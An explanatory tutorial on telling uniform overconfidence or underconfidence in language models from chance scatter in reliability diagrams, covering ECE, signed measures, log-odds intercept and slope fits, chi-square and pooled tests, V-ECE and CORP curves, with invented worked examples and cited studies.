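# Systematic overconfidence and underconfidence in language models: telling a uniform bias from noise in reliability diagrams

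## What does a reliability diagram show, and what does a uniform bias look like on it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability that an answer is right. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots how often the model is right against the probability it gave. A diagonal line from corner to corner marks perfect calibration.

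The points seldom sit exactly on that line. Often they scatter above and below it. If nearly all of them lie on one side, by more than chance explains, the model has a uniform bias, meaning it is either overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout. Someone who knows about a uniform bias can adjust for it, but can't adjust for chance variation.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap suggests overconfidence, but we need a reliability diagram to see whether the models were too sure at every level of confidence or only at some, because the averages combine thousands of answers.

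### Building the diagram

A reliability diagram is made from a list of questions with known answers, the model's answer to each, and its confidence in each answer, meaning the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Researchers obtain that confidence in three ways.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes out when asked. The prompt in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, requests a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to a possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add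 up to one. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs on the same question that end in the same answer, so if eight runs out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%.

A reliability diagram describes a model together with a method of obtaining confidence, because token probability, sampling agreement and stated confidence are different quantities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that wrote a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", in five tokens. The model was unsure about the first token, but the rest were highly predictable once the first was written, so the average over the whole phrase was 0.754. The same paper points out that sampling agreement measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, so it can be high when a model keeps repeating a mistake. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25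 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions.

One then sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence. Michael and colleagues used ten intervals of equal width, plus an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%. Each bin becomes a point on the diagram, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is positive for points below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and negative for points above it, which means underconfidence.

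Here are two invented models, each with 200 answers and the same spread of confidence.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right, model A | Gap, model A | Right, model B | Gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | +5 | 10 (50%) | +5 |
| 65% | 20 | 11 (55%) | +10 | 11 (55%) | +10 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 (65%) | +10 | 34 (85%) | −10 |
| 85% | 60 | 45 (75%) | +10 | 57 (95%) | −10 |
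| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | +10 | 51 (85%) | +10 |

All five of model A's points lie below the diagonal by roughly the same amount, which is what a uniform bias looks like. Model B's points start below the diagonal, jump above it and drop back.

### Why the usual error measure hides direction

The most common one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average size of the gap over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

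ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

The vertical bars remove the sign from each gap before averaging. For model A, the weighted average is (20×5 + 20×10 + 40×10 + 60×10 + 60×10) ÷ 200 = 9.5 percentage points, and for model B it is also 9.5. Both models have an average confidence of 81%, but model A's accuracy is 71.5% and model B's is 81.5%.

Steyvers and colleagues note this limit of ECE, and because of it Michael and colleagues separately report average confidence minus accuracy over a whole question set. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) keep the bins but also keep the sign of the gap, and call the result the net calibration error. They subtract confidence from accuracy, so a negative value means overconfidence, the reverse of the gap defined above.

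The paper's figures for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, include one case where the errors nearly cancel and one where they all run in the same direction. On 100 sentences that the model had to classify as positive or negative, ECE was 3.55 points and the net error was 0.15, so small errors in the two directions almost cancelled. With only 100 sentences, chance could account for much of the 3.55. On 100 math word problems, the model was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 99.8%, giving an ECE of 74.8 and a net error of −74.8. Llama 2, a model from Meta, fell in between on the sentences. Its ECE of 13.4 and net error of +10.4 work out to 11.9 points of underconfidence and 1.5 points of overconfidence. The paper's text at one point mistakenly describes GPT-3.5's −74.8 as underconfidence.

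Comparing the size of the overall gap with ECE gives a quick check for uniform bias. The gap can never exceed ECE, and the two are equal only when no occupied bin errs in the opposite direction from the others. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared the confidence models state in their recommendations with how often the recommended items exist in the catalog. ECE equalled the size of the overall gap in 10 of 12 test conditions. But average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition while accuracy varied by 60 points, so the direction of the error depended mostly on the catalog. When confidence clusters like this, most bins are empty, and two or three bins that err in the same direction are weak evidence that a bias holds at every level of confidence.

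*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on better ways to estimate calibration error, points out that ECE also changes with the number and placement of the bins and comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Chance moves each bin's accuracy slightly off the diagonal, and because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel. In the 65% row of the table above, the gap of 10 points is two answers out of 20. Statistical tests can show when a gap is too large to be due to chance, which is hard to judge by eye.

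Some researchers therefore draw the curve without fixed bins. *ConfidenceBench* uses a smoothed curve, where each point is a weighted average over answers with similar confidence. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) fits the non-decreasing curve that most closely follows the outcomes, so the data determine the bins. Both curves can be read in the same way as one with fixed bins.

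### Shifts, slopes and scatter

The probabilities so far have been about the model's own answers, but a model can also give an event probability, which is how likely it thinks a named event is, such as rain tomorrow or a court ruling by June. The diagram works the same way, except that the vertical axis shows how often the events happened instead of accuracy. Two numbers can summarize the shape of this curve, but only on a different scale.

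The log odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, with the same values negative at 10% and 1%. Unlike probabilities, log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a correction on this scale can never push a forecast past 100%. The scale also stretches the ends: going from 90% to 99% is about as long a step as going from 50% to 92%. On it, one fits a straight line:

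log odds(observed frequency) = a + b × log odds(stated probability)

A standard logistic regression on the individual outcomes estimates the intercept a and the slope b, so no bins are needed. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits this equation to trades on prediction markets, where the price of a contract is treated as the event's probability.

The table gives the percentage of events that happen at each stated probability, for five shapes. The first four rows follow from the equation. The percentages in the last row are invented, and its a and b come from fitting the line to them with equal numbers of events at each stated probability.

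| Shape | a | b | Stated 10% | Stated 30% | Stated 50% | Stated 70% | Stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Shift, probabilities too high | −0.5 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 38 | 59 | 85 |
| Probabilities too extreme | 0 | 0.6 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 79 |
| Probabilities too cautious | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 22 | 50 | 78 | 96 |
| Scatter without direction | about 0 | about 0.9 | 15 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 92 |

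A nonzero a shifts the whole curve to one side of the diagonal. If a is negative, events happen less often than the forecasts imply and the curve lies below the diagonal; if a is positive, it lies above. When b is below 1, the probabilities are too close to 0 or 100% and the curve is flatter than the diagonal, crossing it at 50% if a is 0. When b is above 1, the probabilities are too close to 50% and the curve is steeper than the diagonal.

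Both errors can occur together. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. In such cases the two numbers should be read together, because when the slope b is free to vary, the intercept a determines the observed frequency at a stated 50% and can differ from the average error over all forecasts.

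The gaps in the last row of the table are −5, +6, −6, +6 and −2. They alternate in sign, so they don't show a uniform bias, yet the fitted line is close to perfect. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal. If the zigzag arises only because the bins are small, it is chance scatter. If it persists with thousands of events, the model is miscalibrated in an irregular way that a straight line cannot describe.

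People also make large slope errors. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Before seeing any AI predictions, one group had an average slope of 0.29 and an average intercept of 0.13. With those values in the equation, a stated 90% corresponds to a frequency of about 68%, and a stated 10% to about 37%. The paper uses the terms over-prediction and under-prediction for the shift, and over-extremity and under-extremity for the slope. These terms are useful because they avoid the word "overconfidence", which causes most of the problems discussed below.

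Intercept and slope also apply to confidence in a chosen answer. When a model chooses between two options, its confidence in its choice should be at least 50%, so only the right half of the diagram has points. On that half, a negative shift and a slope below 1 both leave every point under the diagonal, so both count as uniform overconfidence. The way the gap changes with confidence can help to tell them apart. With the values in the table, the shift produces a gap of 12 percentage points at 50% confidence and 5 at 90%, whereas the flat slope produces no gap at 50% and a gap of 11 at 90%.

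### What the diagram leaves out

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A uniform bias does not affect discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad. Lowering every confidence by the same amount does not change the ranking of the answers, so the AUC stays the same. Models with similar AUCs can therefore be biased in opposite directions. In the results of Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had AUCs of about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions and were overconfident, with curves below the diagonal. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.78 on short-answer trivia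 questions and was somewhat underconfident.

The difference can have large effects in practice. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on data from two million patients. The models had similar AUCs (0.771 and 0.776, respectively), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment began at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

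The opposite defect appears as a flat curve. In *ConfidenceBench*, the curve for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was nearly horizontal because the model's accuracy had little relation to the confidence it stated. The gap between confidence and accuracy in such a model varies with the confidence level, and shifting every stated confidence by the same amount would not make them informative.

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one costs 0.81. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average into three parts:

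Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so the forecaster can't influence it. Because the Brier score combines calibration with other components, a good score doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, and the most accurate model may not have the best score. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right most often, on 82.7% of questions, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Claude's smoothed calibration error was also about half of Gemini's, 0.059 against 0.115. These measures are all unsigned, so they don't show whether either model was overconfident or underconfident.

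### Two meanings of "overconfident"

Psychologists encountered this ambiguity decades before language models. *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. In one, people choose between two answers and rate their confidence in the choice from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence then means confidence above the percentage correct; people who report 90% are typically right 70% to 80% of the time. In the other, the experimenter picks one of the answers and people rate the probability that it is true from 0% to 100%. Overconfidence then means that ratings above 50% are too high and ratings below 50% are too low.

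Overconfidence in a chosen answer appears on the diagram as a curve below the diagonal, which is a uniform bias. Overconfidence in event probabilities appears as a curve that starts above the diagonal, crosses it somewhere in the middle, and ends below it. Someone glancing at this second curve might mistake it for errors with no consistent direction.

Event probabilities can be converted to confidences by keeping every number above 50% and subtracting every number below 50% from 100%. A forecast of 10% that an event will happen becomes 90% confidence that it will not, and the forecast counts as right if the event doesn't happen. The conversion doesn't change the Brier score, because the squared error is the same whichever outcome the forecast is stated for, but it can completely change the reliability diagram.

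Suppose a model gives 10% to 100 events, of which 20 happen, and 90% to another 100, of which 80 happen. On the event scale, the gaps are −10 and +10 points, and they average zero. On the confidence scale, the model has 90% confidence in "no" for the first hundred and in "yes" for the second, and it is right 80 times in each. Both groups therefore fall on the same point below the diagonal, at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy. The two opposite gaps on the event scale come from one uniform bias, for which a is 0 and b is about 0.63 in the equation.

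The conversion can also hide an error. Suppose a model gives 30% to 100 events, of which 20 happen, and 70% to another 100, of which 60 happen. On the event scale, both forecasts are 10 points too high, with an intercept of about −0.5 and a slope close to 1. After conversion, the first 100 forecasts have 70% confidence in "no", and 80 are right. The second 100 have 70% confidence in "yes", and 60 are right. In total, 140 of the 200 forecasts are right, which is exactly 70%, so the point sits on the diagonal and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

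The Brier score is 0.21 on both the event scale and the confidence scale, which confirms that the miscalibration is only hidden on the confidence scale. On the event scale, the score is 0.01 for miscalibration, minus 0.04 for discrimination, plus 0.24 for uncertainty. On the confidence scale, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero because every forecast is 70%, and uncertainty accounts for the whole 0.21.

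The cancellation also depends on having equal numbers of 70% and 30% forecasts. If the model gives 70% to 300 events and 30% to 100, with the same frequencies as before, it is right 260 times out of 400, or 65%, and looks overconfident by five points. If the two counts are swapped, it is right 75% of the time and looks underconfident by five points. The model overestimates how often events happen by the same amount in all three cases. Only the mix of questions differs, and a question writer could change that mix at will by reversing the wording ("will the bill fail?" instead of "will the bill pass?").

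At each stated probability, Berta and colleagues check which outcome the model favors. They call the model overconfident there if that outcome happens less often than the model predicted, and underconfident if it happens more often, then add up the two kinds of error separately. In the example with 10% and 90%, all 10 points count as overconfidence. In the example with 30% and 70% in equal numbers, the forecasts of 30% contribute 5 points of underconfidence and the forecasts of 70% contribute 5 points of overconfidence. These errors no longer vanish because the method doesn't pool "yes" and "no" forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes.

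A claim that a model is overconfident therefore doesn't specify the direction of the error until its author names the scale, and papers use different scales. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* applies "underconfidence" to market prices with a slope above 1, meaning that the prices are too close to 50%. Most studies of question answering mean a gap between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and its accuracy. Sometimes both scales appear in a single paper. On five of their question sets, Michael and colleagues measured models' confidence in answers the models had produced themselves. On the sixth, HaluEval, they supplied 2,000 answers, half of them deliberately false, and asked for the probability that each was correct. This is an event probability, so a model that gives 5% is very confident that the answer is false. Of the supplied answers, 52% were in fact correct, so an average probability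 above 52% means that the models assigned the answers too high a probability overall. This error is a shift, and a model can make it even if all its probabilities are close to 50%.

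## How can a uniform bias be told apart from chance scatter in the bins?

Chance alone moves points off the diagonal. A row of points below it could therefore reflect a uniform bias or just chance, and points on both sides could reflect chance or real overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. To tell these apart, one calculates how large the gaps would be if chance were the only cause and compares them with the gaps in the data.

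Two new hypothetical models, A and B, have each answered 500 questions. Each bin holds 100 answers, all given with the confidence shown. Gaps and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Confidence | Right, model A | Gap, model A | Right, model B | Gap, model B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | +5 | 50 | +5 | 5.0 |
| 65% | 59 | +6 | 71 | −6 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 70 | +5 | 70 | +5 | 4.3 |
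| 85% | 79 | +6 | 91 | −6 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 91 | +4 | 91 | +4 | 2.2 |

Like the earlier pair, these two models have equal ECEs. Both are 5.2 points, because the models' gaps differ only in sign, at 65% and 85%.

### Testing the bins separately and together

In a calibrated model, the number of right answers in a bin varies like the number of heads from a weighted coin. For a bin of n answers with confidence p, the typical size of a chance gap is the standard error:

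standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 100 answers at 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100), or 4.3 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z-score. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond ±1.96 in 5% of cases, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The largest z-score in the table is 1.8, in the 95% bin, so the gap in any single bin is not significant for either model.

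Testing each bin separately gives false alarms and misses real gaps. A perfectly calibrated model has a 23% chance of showing at least one significant gap with five bins, and a 40% chance with ten. A bin at 75% confidence needs about 590 answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points.

Having all five points on the same side of the diagonal is also weaker evidence of a uniform bias than it looks. If each point is equally likely to fall above or below, this happens one time in 16. That is a p-value (the probability that chance alone gives a result at least this extreme) of about 0.06. Ten out of ten points on one side would be much stronger evidence, since chance produces that only one time in 512.

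A chi-square test combines the bins by squaring the z-scores and adding them up. For model A, the sum is 1.0 + 1.6 + 1.3 + 2.8 + 3.4 = 10.1. Chance alone would give about 5 on average, because each of the five bins contributes one degree of freedom. It would give 10.1 or more about 7% of the time, which is the p-value. Model B has the same chi-square and p-value, because squaring removes the signs, as taking absolute values does in ECE.

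Van Calster and colleagues recommend against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the best-known chi-square test over bins, partly because its p-value shows neither the type nor the extent of the miscalibration. The test also depends on an artificial grouping and often misses real errors. A chi-square test over bins is still a useful first step if other tests follow it.

### Testing the pooled gap

The pooled gap is the average confidence over all answers minus the overall accuracy. Model A's average confidence is 75%, so it should have 375 right answers out of 500, but it has 349. The standard error of the count is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all 500 answers. The sum is 83.75, so the standard error is 9.2. Model A is 26 answers short, or 2.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.005. Model B has 373 right answers, so it is 2 short, or 0.2 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.83.

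Model A's pooled gap is 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.0), and model B's is 0.4 (−3.2 to 4.0). The pooled test detects model A's bias when the chi-square test doesn't because the chi-square test tests for every possible pattern of gaps, so it needs more evidence to detect any one of them. The pooled test tests for only one pattern, an error in the same direction on average.

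A significant pooled gap doesn't show that the bias is uniform. If all 26 missing answers came from the 55% bin, the z-score would still be 2.8, but the model would be perfectly calibrated at every other level. A quick check is to subtract the pooled gap from the gap in every bin and recalculate chi-square. For model A, chi-square falls from 10.1 to about 0.4, so a constant shift accounts for nearly all of it. For model B, it falls only to 9.7. In the example where all the missing answers came from one bin, it would be about 28 after the subtraction.

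Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, make this split exact for squared errors by dividing miscalibration into an unconditional part, which a constant shift removes, and a conditional part, which remains. The unconditional part equals the square of the average bias. In the example, the average squared gap is 27.6 for both models. The square of the pooled gap is 27.0 for model A (98% of the total) and 0.16 for model B (less than 1%).

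Gneiting and Resin don't apply the split to probabilities, because adding a constant can push a forecast below 0% or above 100%. No forecast in the example leaves that range, but some could for a model with many answers at 2% or 99%. Adding the constant to the log-odds instead avoids the problem.

### Fitting a line and testing what it leaves

A bias can have the same direction in every bin but vary in size. A model might be overconfident by 1 percentage point at 55% confidence and by 15 at 95%. Subtracting the average gap would still leave large gaps, even though all the bins lie below the diagonal. The last step is therefore to fit the intercept a and slope b on the log-odds scale and check whether the remaining gaps are larger than chance would produce.

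With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept measures a pure shift. It is −0.29 for model A, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.09, and −0.02 for model B, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.19. Both estimates agree with the pooled test.

If the slope is also free to vary, model A has an intercept of −0.15 and a slope of 0.85. The intervals are now wide (−0.47 to 0.18 for the intercept and 0.60 to 1.10 for the slope), and each includes the value for perfect calibration. Neither interval alone shows miscalibration, but a joint test of both numbers gives a p-value of about 0.01. Because a shift and a flat slope look similar when every confidence is above 50%, the data can show that the curve is too low without showing which of the two is responsible. The test should therefore cover both numbers together, or keep the slope at 1 if the question is only about direction.

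The fitted line leaves a chi-square of about 0.1 for model A and 9.5 for model B.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest z-score in a single bin | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chi-square over five bins | 10.1 (p = 0.07) | 10.1 (p = 0.07) |
| Pooled gap | 5.2 points (p = 0.005) | 0.4 points (p = 0.83) |
| Chi-square after subtracting the pooled gap | 0.4 (p = 0.98) | 9.7 (p = 0.045) |
| Intercept and slope | −0.15 and 0.85 | 0.02 and 0.95 |
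| Chi-square after fitting the line | 0.1 (p = 0.99) | 9.5 (p = 0.02) |

Model A has a uniform bias. Model B has no detectable bias in either direction, but it's unclear whether its zigzag is chance scatter or irregular miscalibration. Model B's p-value falls from 0.07 to 0.02 down the table because fitting a shift or a line uses up degrees of freedom but explains almost none of the zigzag. An analyst who ran all three tests and reported only the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence, so it's better to choose the test before seeing the data.

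More data would show whether model B's scatter is due to chance. If model B answered 1,000 questions with the same proportions right, every chi-square would double. The total would be 20.2, with a p-value of about 0.001, and about 19 would remain after fitting the line, with a p-value below 0.001. This would show that model B is irregularly miscalibrated, with underconfidence at 65% and 85% and overconfidence in the other bins. Its pooled gap would still be 0.4 points and statistically insignificant.

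Medicine has examples of both a shift and a slope error. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested a score that predicts whether a patient's circulation returns after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The intercept was +0.71 (interval 0.36 to 1.05), and the slope was 0.90 (interval 0.62 to 1.18, which includes 1). The score was therefore too pessimistic by a fairly constant amount on the log-odds scale. With this intercept and a slope of 1, a predicted 30% corresponds to an actual chance of about 47%. The grouped test was also significant (chi-square 28.6), but only the intercept shows the direction of the error.

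Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) report the opposite case in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. They used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its overall calibration was almost perfect, with an intercept of 0.019 (interval −0.026 to 0.064). But its slope was 0.72 (interval 0.70 to 0.75), and it overestimated risks above about 20%. A test of the pooled gap would not have detected this, even with so many patients, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

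### Measures that keep the sign

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses a signed ECE. This is the same measure as Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's net calibration error, so negative values again mean overconfidence.

Unlike ECE, signed ECE doesn't take the absolute value of each bin's gap. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers and adding them up therefore gives overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the bins are drawn. This is the pooled gap with the opposite sign, so the pooled test applies to it directly.

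Signed ECE can also be at or near zero for a miscalibrated model, as it is for Model B at −0.4 points. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that the absolute value of signed ECE was usually close to ordinary ECE because most of their models erred in one direction on nearly all predictions. Their models were neural networks that classify images and text or predict quantities, so language models that state their own confidence may behave differently. They always report signed and ordinary ECE together, which is a sensible precaution.

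One can also add up overconfidence and underconfidence separately. Model A has 5.2 points of overconfidence and no underconfidence, while model B has 2.8 points of overconfidence and 2.4 of underconfidence. Each model's two totals add up to its ECE, and their difference is the pooled gap.

Chance inflates both parts, because every bin that happens to fall on one side adds to that side's total. Berta and colleagues avoid this by using different answers to find the direction of the error and to measure its size. Their method, V-ECE, works as follows:

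1. Divide the answers into five groups, set one aside, and fit a correction curve to the other four. The curve estimates how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
2. For each answer in the group set aside, check whether the curve lies below the model's confidence (suggesting overconfidence) or above it (suggesting underconfidence).
3. Where the curve suggests overconfidence, take confidence minus outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Where it suggests underconfidence, take outcome minus confidence.
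4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, add up the two kinds separately, and divide both sums by the total number of answers.

If noise puts the curve on the wrong side of the diagonal, the new answers' contributions will average zero or less. The estimate is therefore on average no higher than the true error, apart from a small increase from setting negative estimates to zero. The curve doesn't need to be accurate, because only its side of the diagonal matters.

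Berta and colleagues tested the method on simulated forecasts. V-ECE measured no underconfidence when the forecasts were overconfident throughout, and it split the error evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence when the forecasts erred equally in both directions. They also compared it with other methods on 176 classifiers, using outcomes constructed so that the true calibration error was known. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88% of trials, typically by about a third. V-ECE was too high in 27%, and its typical estimate was 84% of the true value. The classifiers used tabular data, and many were already close to calibrated, which is where every method is least accurate.

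The two parts of V-ECE measure the size of each kind of error, but they don't come with a p-value. A little underconfidence alongside a lot of overconfidence is still compatible with a uniform bias. Judging whether the smaller part is more than chance scatter requires a confidence interval around it, which can be obtained, for example, by repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the questions.

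### Curves without chosen bins

The choice of bin edges can greatly change how a reliability diagram looks. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. Dividing the same forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 equal intervals produced drastically different diagrams, and the one with 10 had a sharp spike at about 25% that the data didn't support.

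Their alternative, CORP, is the non-decreasing curve mentioned earlier, which they compute by isotonic regression. The algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and starts with each distinct confidence level as its own group. Whenever a group has lower accuracy than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined accuracy, until accuracy never falls from one group to the next. The remaining groups serve as the bins.

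For model A, accuracy already rises from each level to the next, so CORP leaves the five points unchanged. For model B, accuracy falls from 71% at 65% confidence to 70% at 75% confidence, so CORP merges those levels at 70.5%. It also merges the top two levels, which both have an accuracy of 91%. The resulting curve has steps at 50%, 70.5% and 91% and crosses the diagonal several times. CORP removes dips, which are often noise, but it doesn't force the curve to one side of the diagonal.

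For one of the Niamey forecasting systems, CORP assigned a rain frequency of 12.5% to all forecasts between 17% and 38%. A long flat stretch like this means the forecasts in that range failed to separate rainy days from dry ones.

A CORP curve also varies by chance, and a consistency band around the diagonal shows how much. To build the band, researchers assume the model's probabilities are correct, repeatedly simulate new outcomes from them, and recompute the curve each time. At each probability, the band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves. Chance alone would rarely put the real curve outside the band at a given point.

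A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. The simulation is similar to the one for a consistency band, but it draws outcomes from the corrected probabilities instead of the original ones. A confidence band is more convenient than a consistency band for judging how large the bias might be, but less convenient for testing calibration.

On such a diagram, a uniform bias appears as a curve that stays on one side of the diagonal and outside the band over much of its length. Dimitriadis and colleagues later used CORP curves to compare forecasts of solar flares. The curves for the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin forecasts lay below the diagonal, so both forecasts overpredicted flares. The forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was well calibrated.

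The bands have the same weakness as bin-by-bin tests because they apply to one point at a time. A calibrated model's curve has a 10% chance of leaving a 90% band at any given point, so its chance of leaving the band somewhere is higher. A small, consistent bias can also stay inside the band everywhere, so the pooled test is still needed when the diagram has a band. For example, all five of model A's points lie within 1.96 standard errors of the diagonal, yet its pooled gap is clearly significant.

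### Why ECE is never zero

The chance gaps that keep ECE above zero average about 0.8 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 3.2 points with 500 answers in the example's five bins, 0.7 points with 10,000 answers in the same five bins, and 4.5 points with 500 answers in ten bins. An ECE of 4 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers and bins.

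*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the upward bias of binned measures grows as the true error shrinks, so it is largest for the best-calibrated models. It also found that the best estimation method depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which is usually the unknown being estimated.

Bins can also make the error look too small. Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident answers cancel, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the true binned error can never exceed the error without bins. Using more bins hides fewer real errors but makes the chance gaps larger. The same paper finds that the upward bias becomes negligible if the number of bins is small compared with the number of answers.

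Merging bins can cancel gaps of opposite sign. In the example, combining the 55% and 65% bins, and the 75% and 85% bins, changes model B's gaps to −0.5, −0.5 and +4 points and lowers its ECE from 5.2 to 1.2. Model A's ECE stays at 5.2 because all its gaps have the same sign. Recalculating ECE with different bins is therefore a useful check for uniform bias. If the value hardly changes, the gaps probably have the same sign.

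Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can hide miscalibration by choosing how many groups to use. They recommend a smoothed curve with a confidence interval, with grouped points only as a supplement.

### Bins with few answers, or with answers at 100%

Bins with few answers can show large gaps by chance. If a bin has four answers at 55% confidence and one is right, the gap is 30 points, but a calibrated model would get one or none right about a quarter of the time. A diagram should show how many answers each point represents, for instance with a histogram below it.

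The z-score becomes unreliable when a bin is expected to contain very few wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 20 answers and two are wrong. The z-score is about 4, which normally corresponds to a probability below one in 10,000, but the exact probability of two or more wrong answers is 1.7%. Even in model A's 95% bin, which has 100 answers, the exact probability of nine or more wrong answers is 6%, compared with 3% from the z-score. For bins near 100%, it's safer to calculate the exact probability or to merge bins until each is expected to contain at least five right and five wrong answers.

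Answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% need separate treatment. Their standard error is zero, so a single wrong answer proves them miscalibrated, and their log odds are infinite, so they can't be included in the line fit. Many language models state 100% often, and replacing it with 99% or 99.9% before fitting can change the slope considerably. Reporting the accuracy of these answers separately avoids having to choose an arbitrary replacement.

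### Answers that aren't independent

All the standard errors above assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same assumption for their bands and note that it may not hold in practice. It often fails in tests of language models, where researchers may run the same question ten times, ask several questions about one passage, or include dozens of forecasts that depend on one election.

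Suppose model A's 500 answers came from 50 questions with ten runs each. If the model were always right or always wrong on a given question, there would be only 50 independent results. The standard error of the pooled gap would be about 3.2 times as large (√10), and the z-score would fall from 2.8 to 0.9, which is not significant. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the standard error would be about 2.3 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the z-score would be 1.2, which is still not significant.

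Dependence between forecasts can also look like a uniform bias. If a surprising election result makes 40 related forecasts wrong, and the model's confidence in them ranged from 55% to 95%, accuracy falls in every bin. The diagram then shows a row of points below the diagonal, although a single chance event caused all 40 errors. Adding more forecasts about the same election wouldn't help distinguish this from a uniform bias.

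The analysis should treat all answers about the same question, passage or event as one unit. One can average the gap between confidence and accuracy within each unit and test the averages, or resample whole units instead of single answers. The intervals usually get wider, but they then reflect the amount of independent evidence. Neither method removes random error in the model's confidence.

### When a test finds nothing

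A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a model is calibrated. With 500 answers distributed as in the example, a real pooled gap of 2 points would be significant only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,300 answers, while a gap of 5 points would require about 525.

A full curve needs still more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in which the event happens and 200 in which it doesn't. For a language model that is right 90% of the time, getting 200 wrong answers takes about 2,000 questions. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for small datasets.

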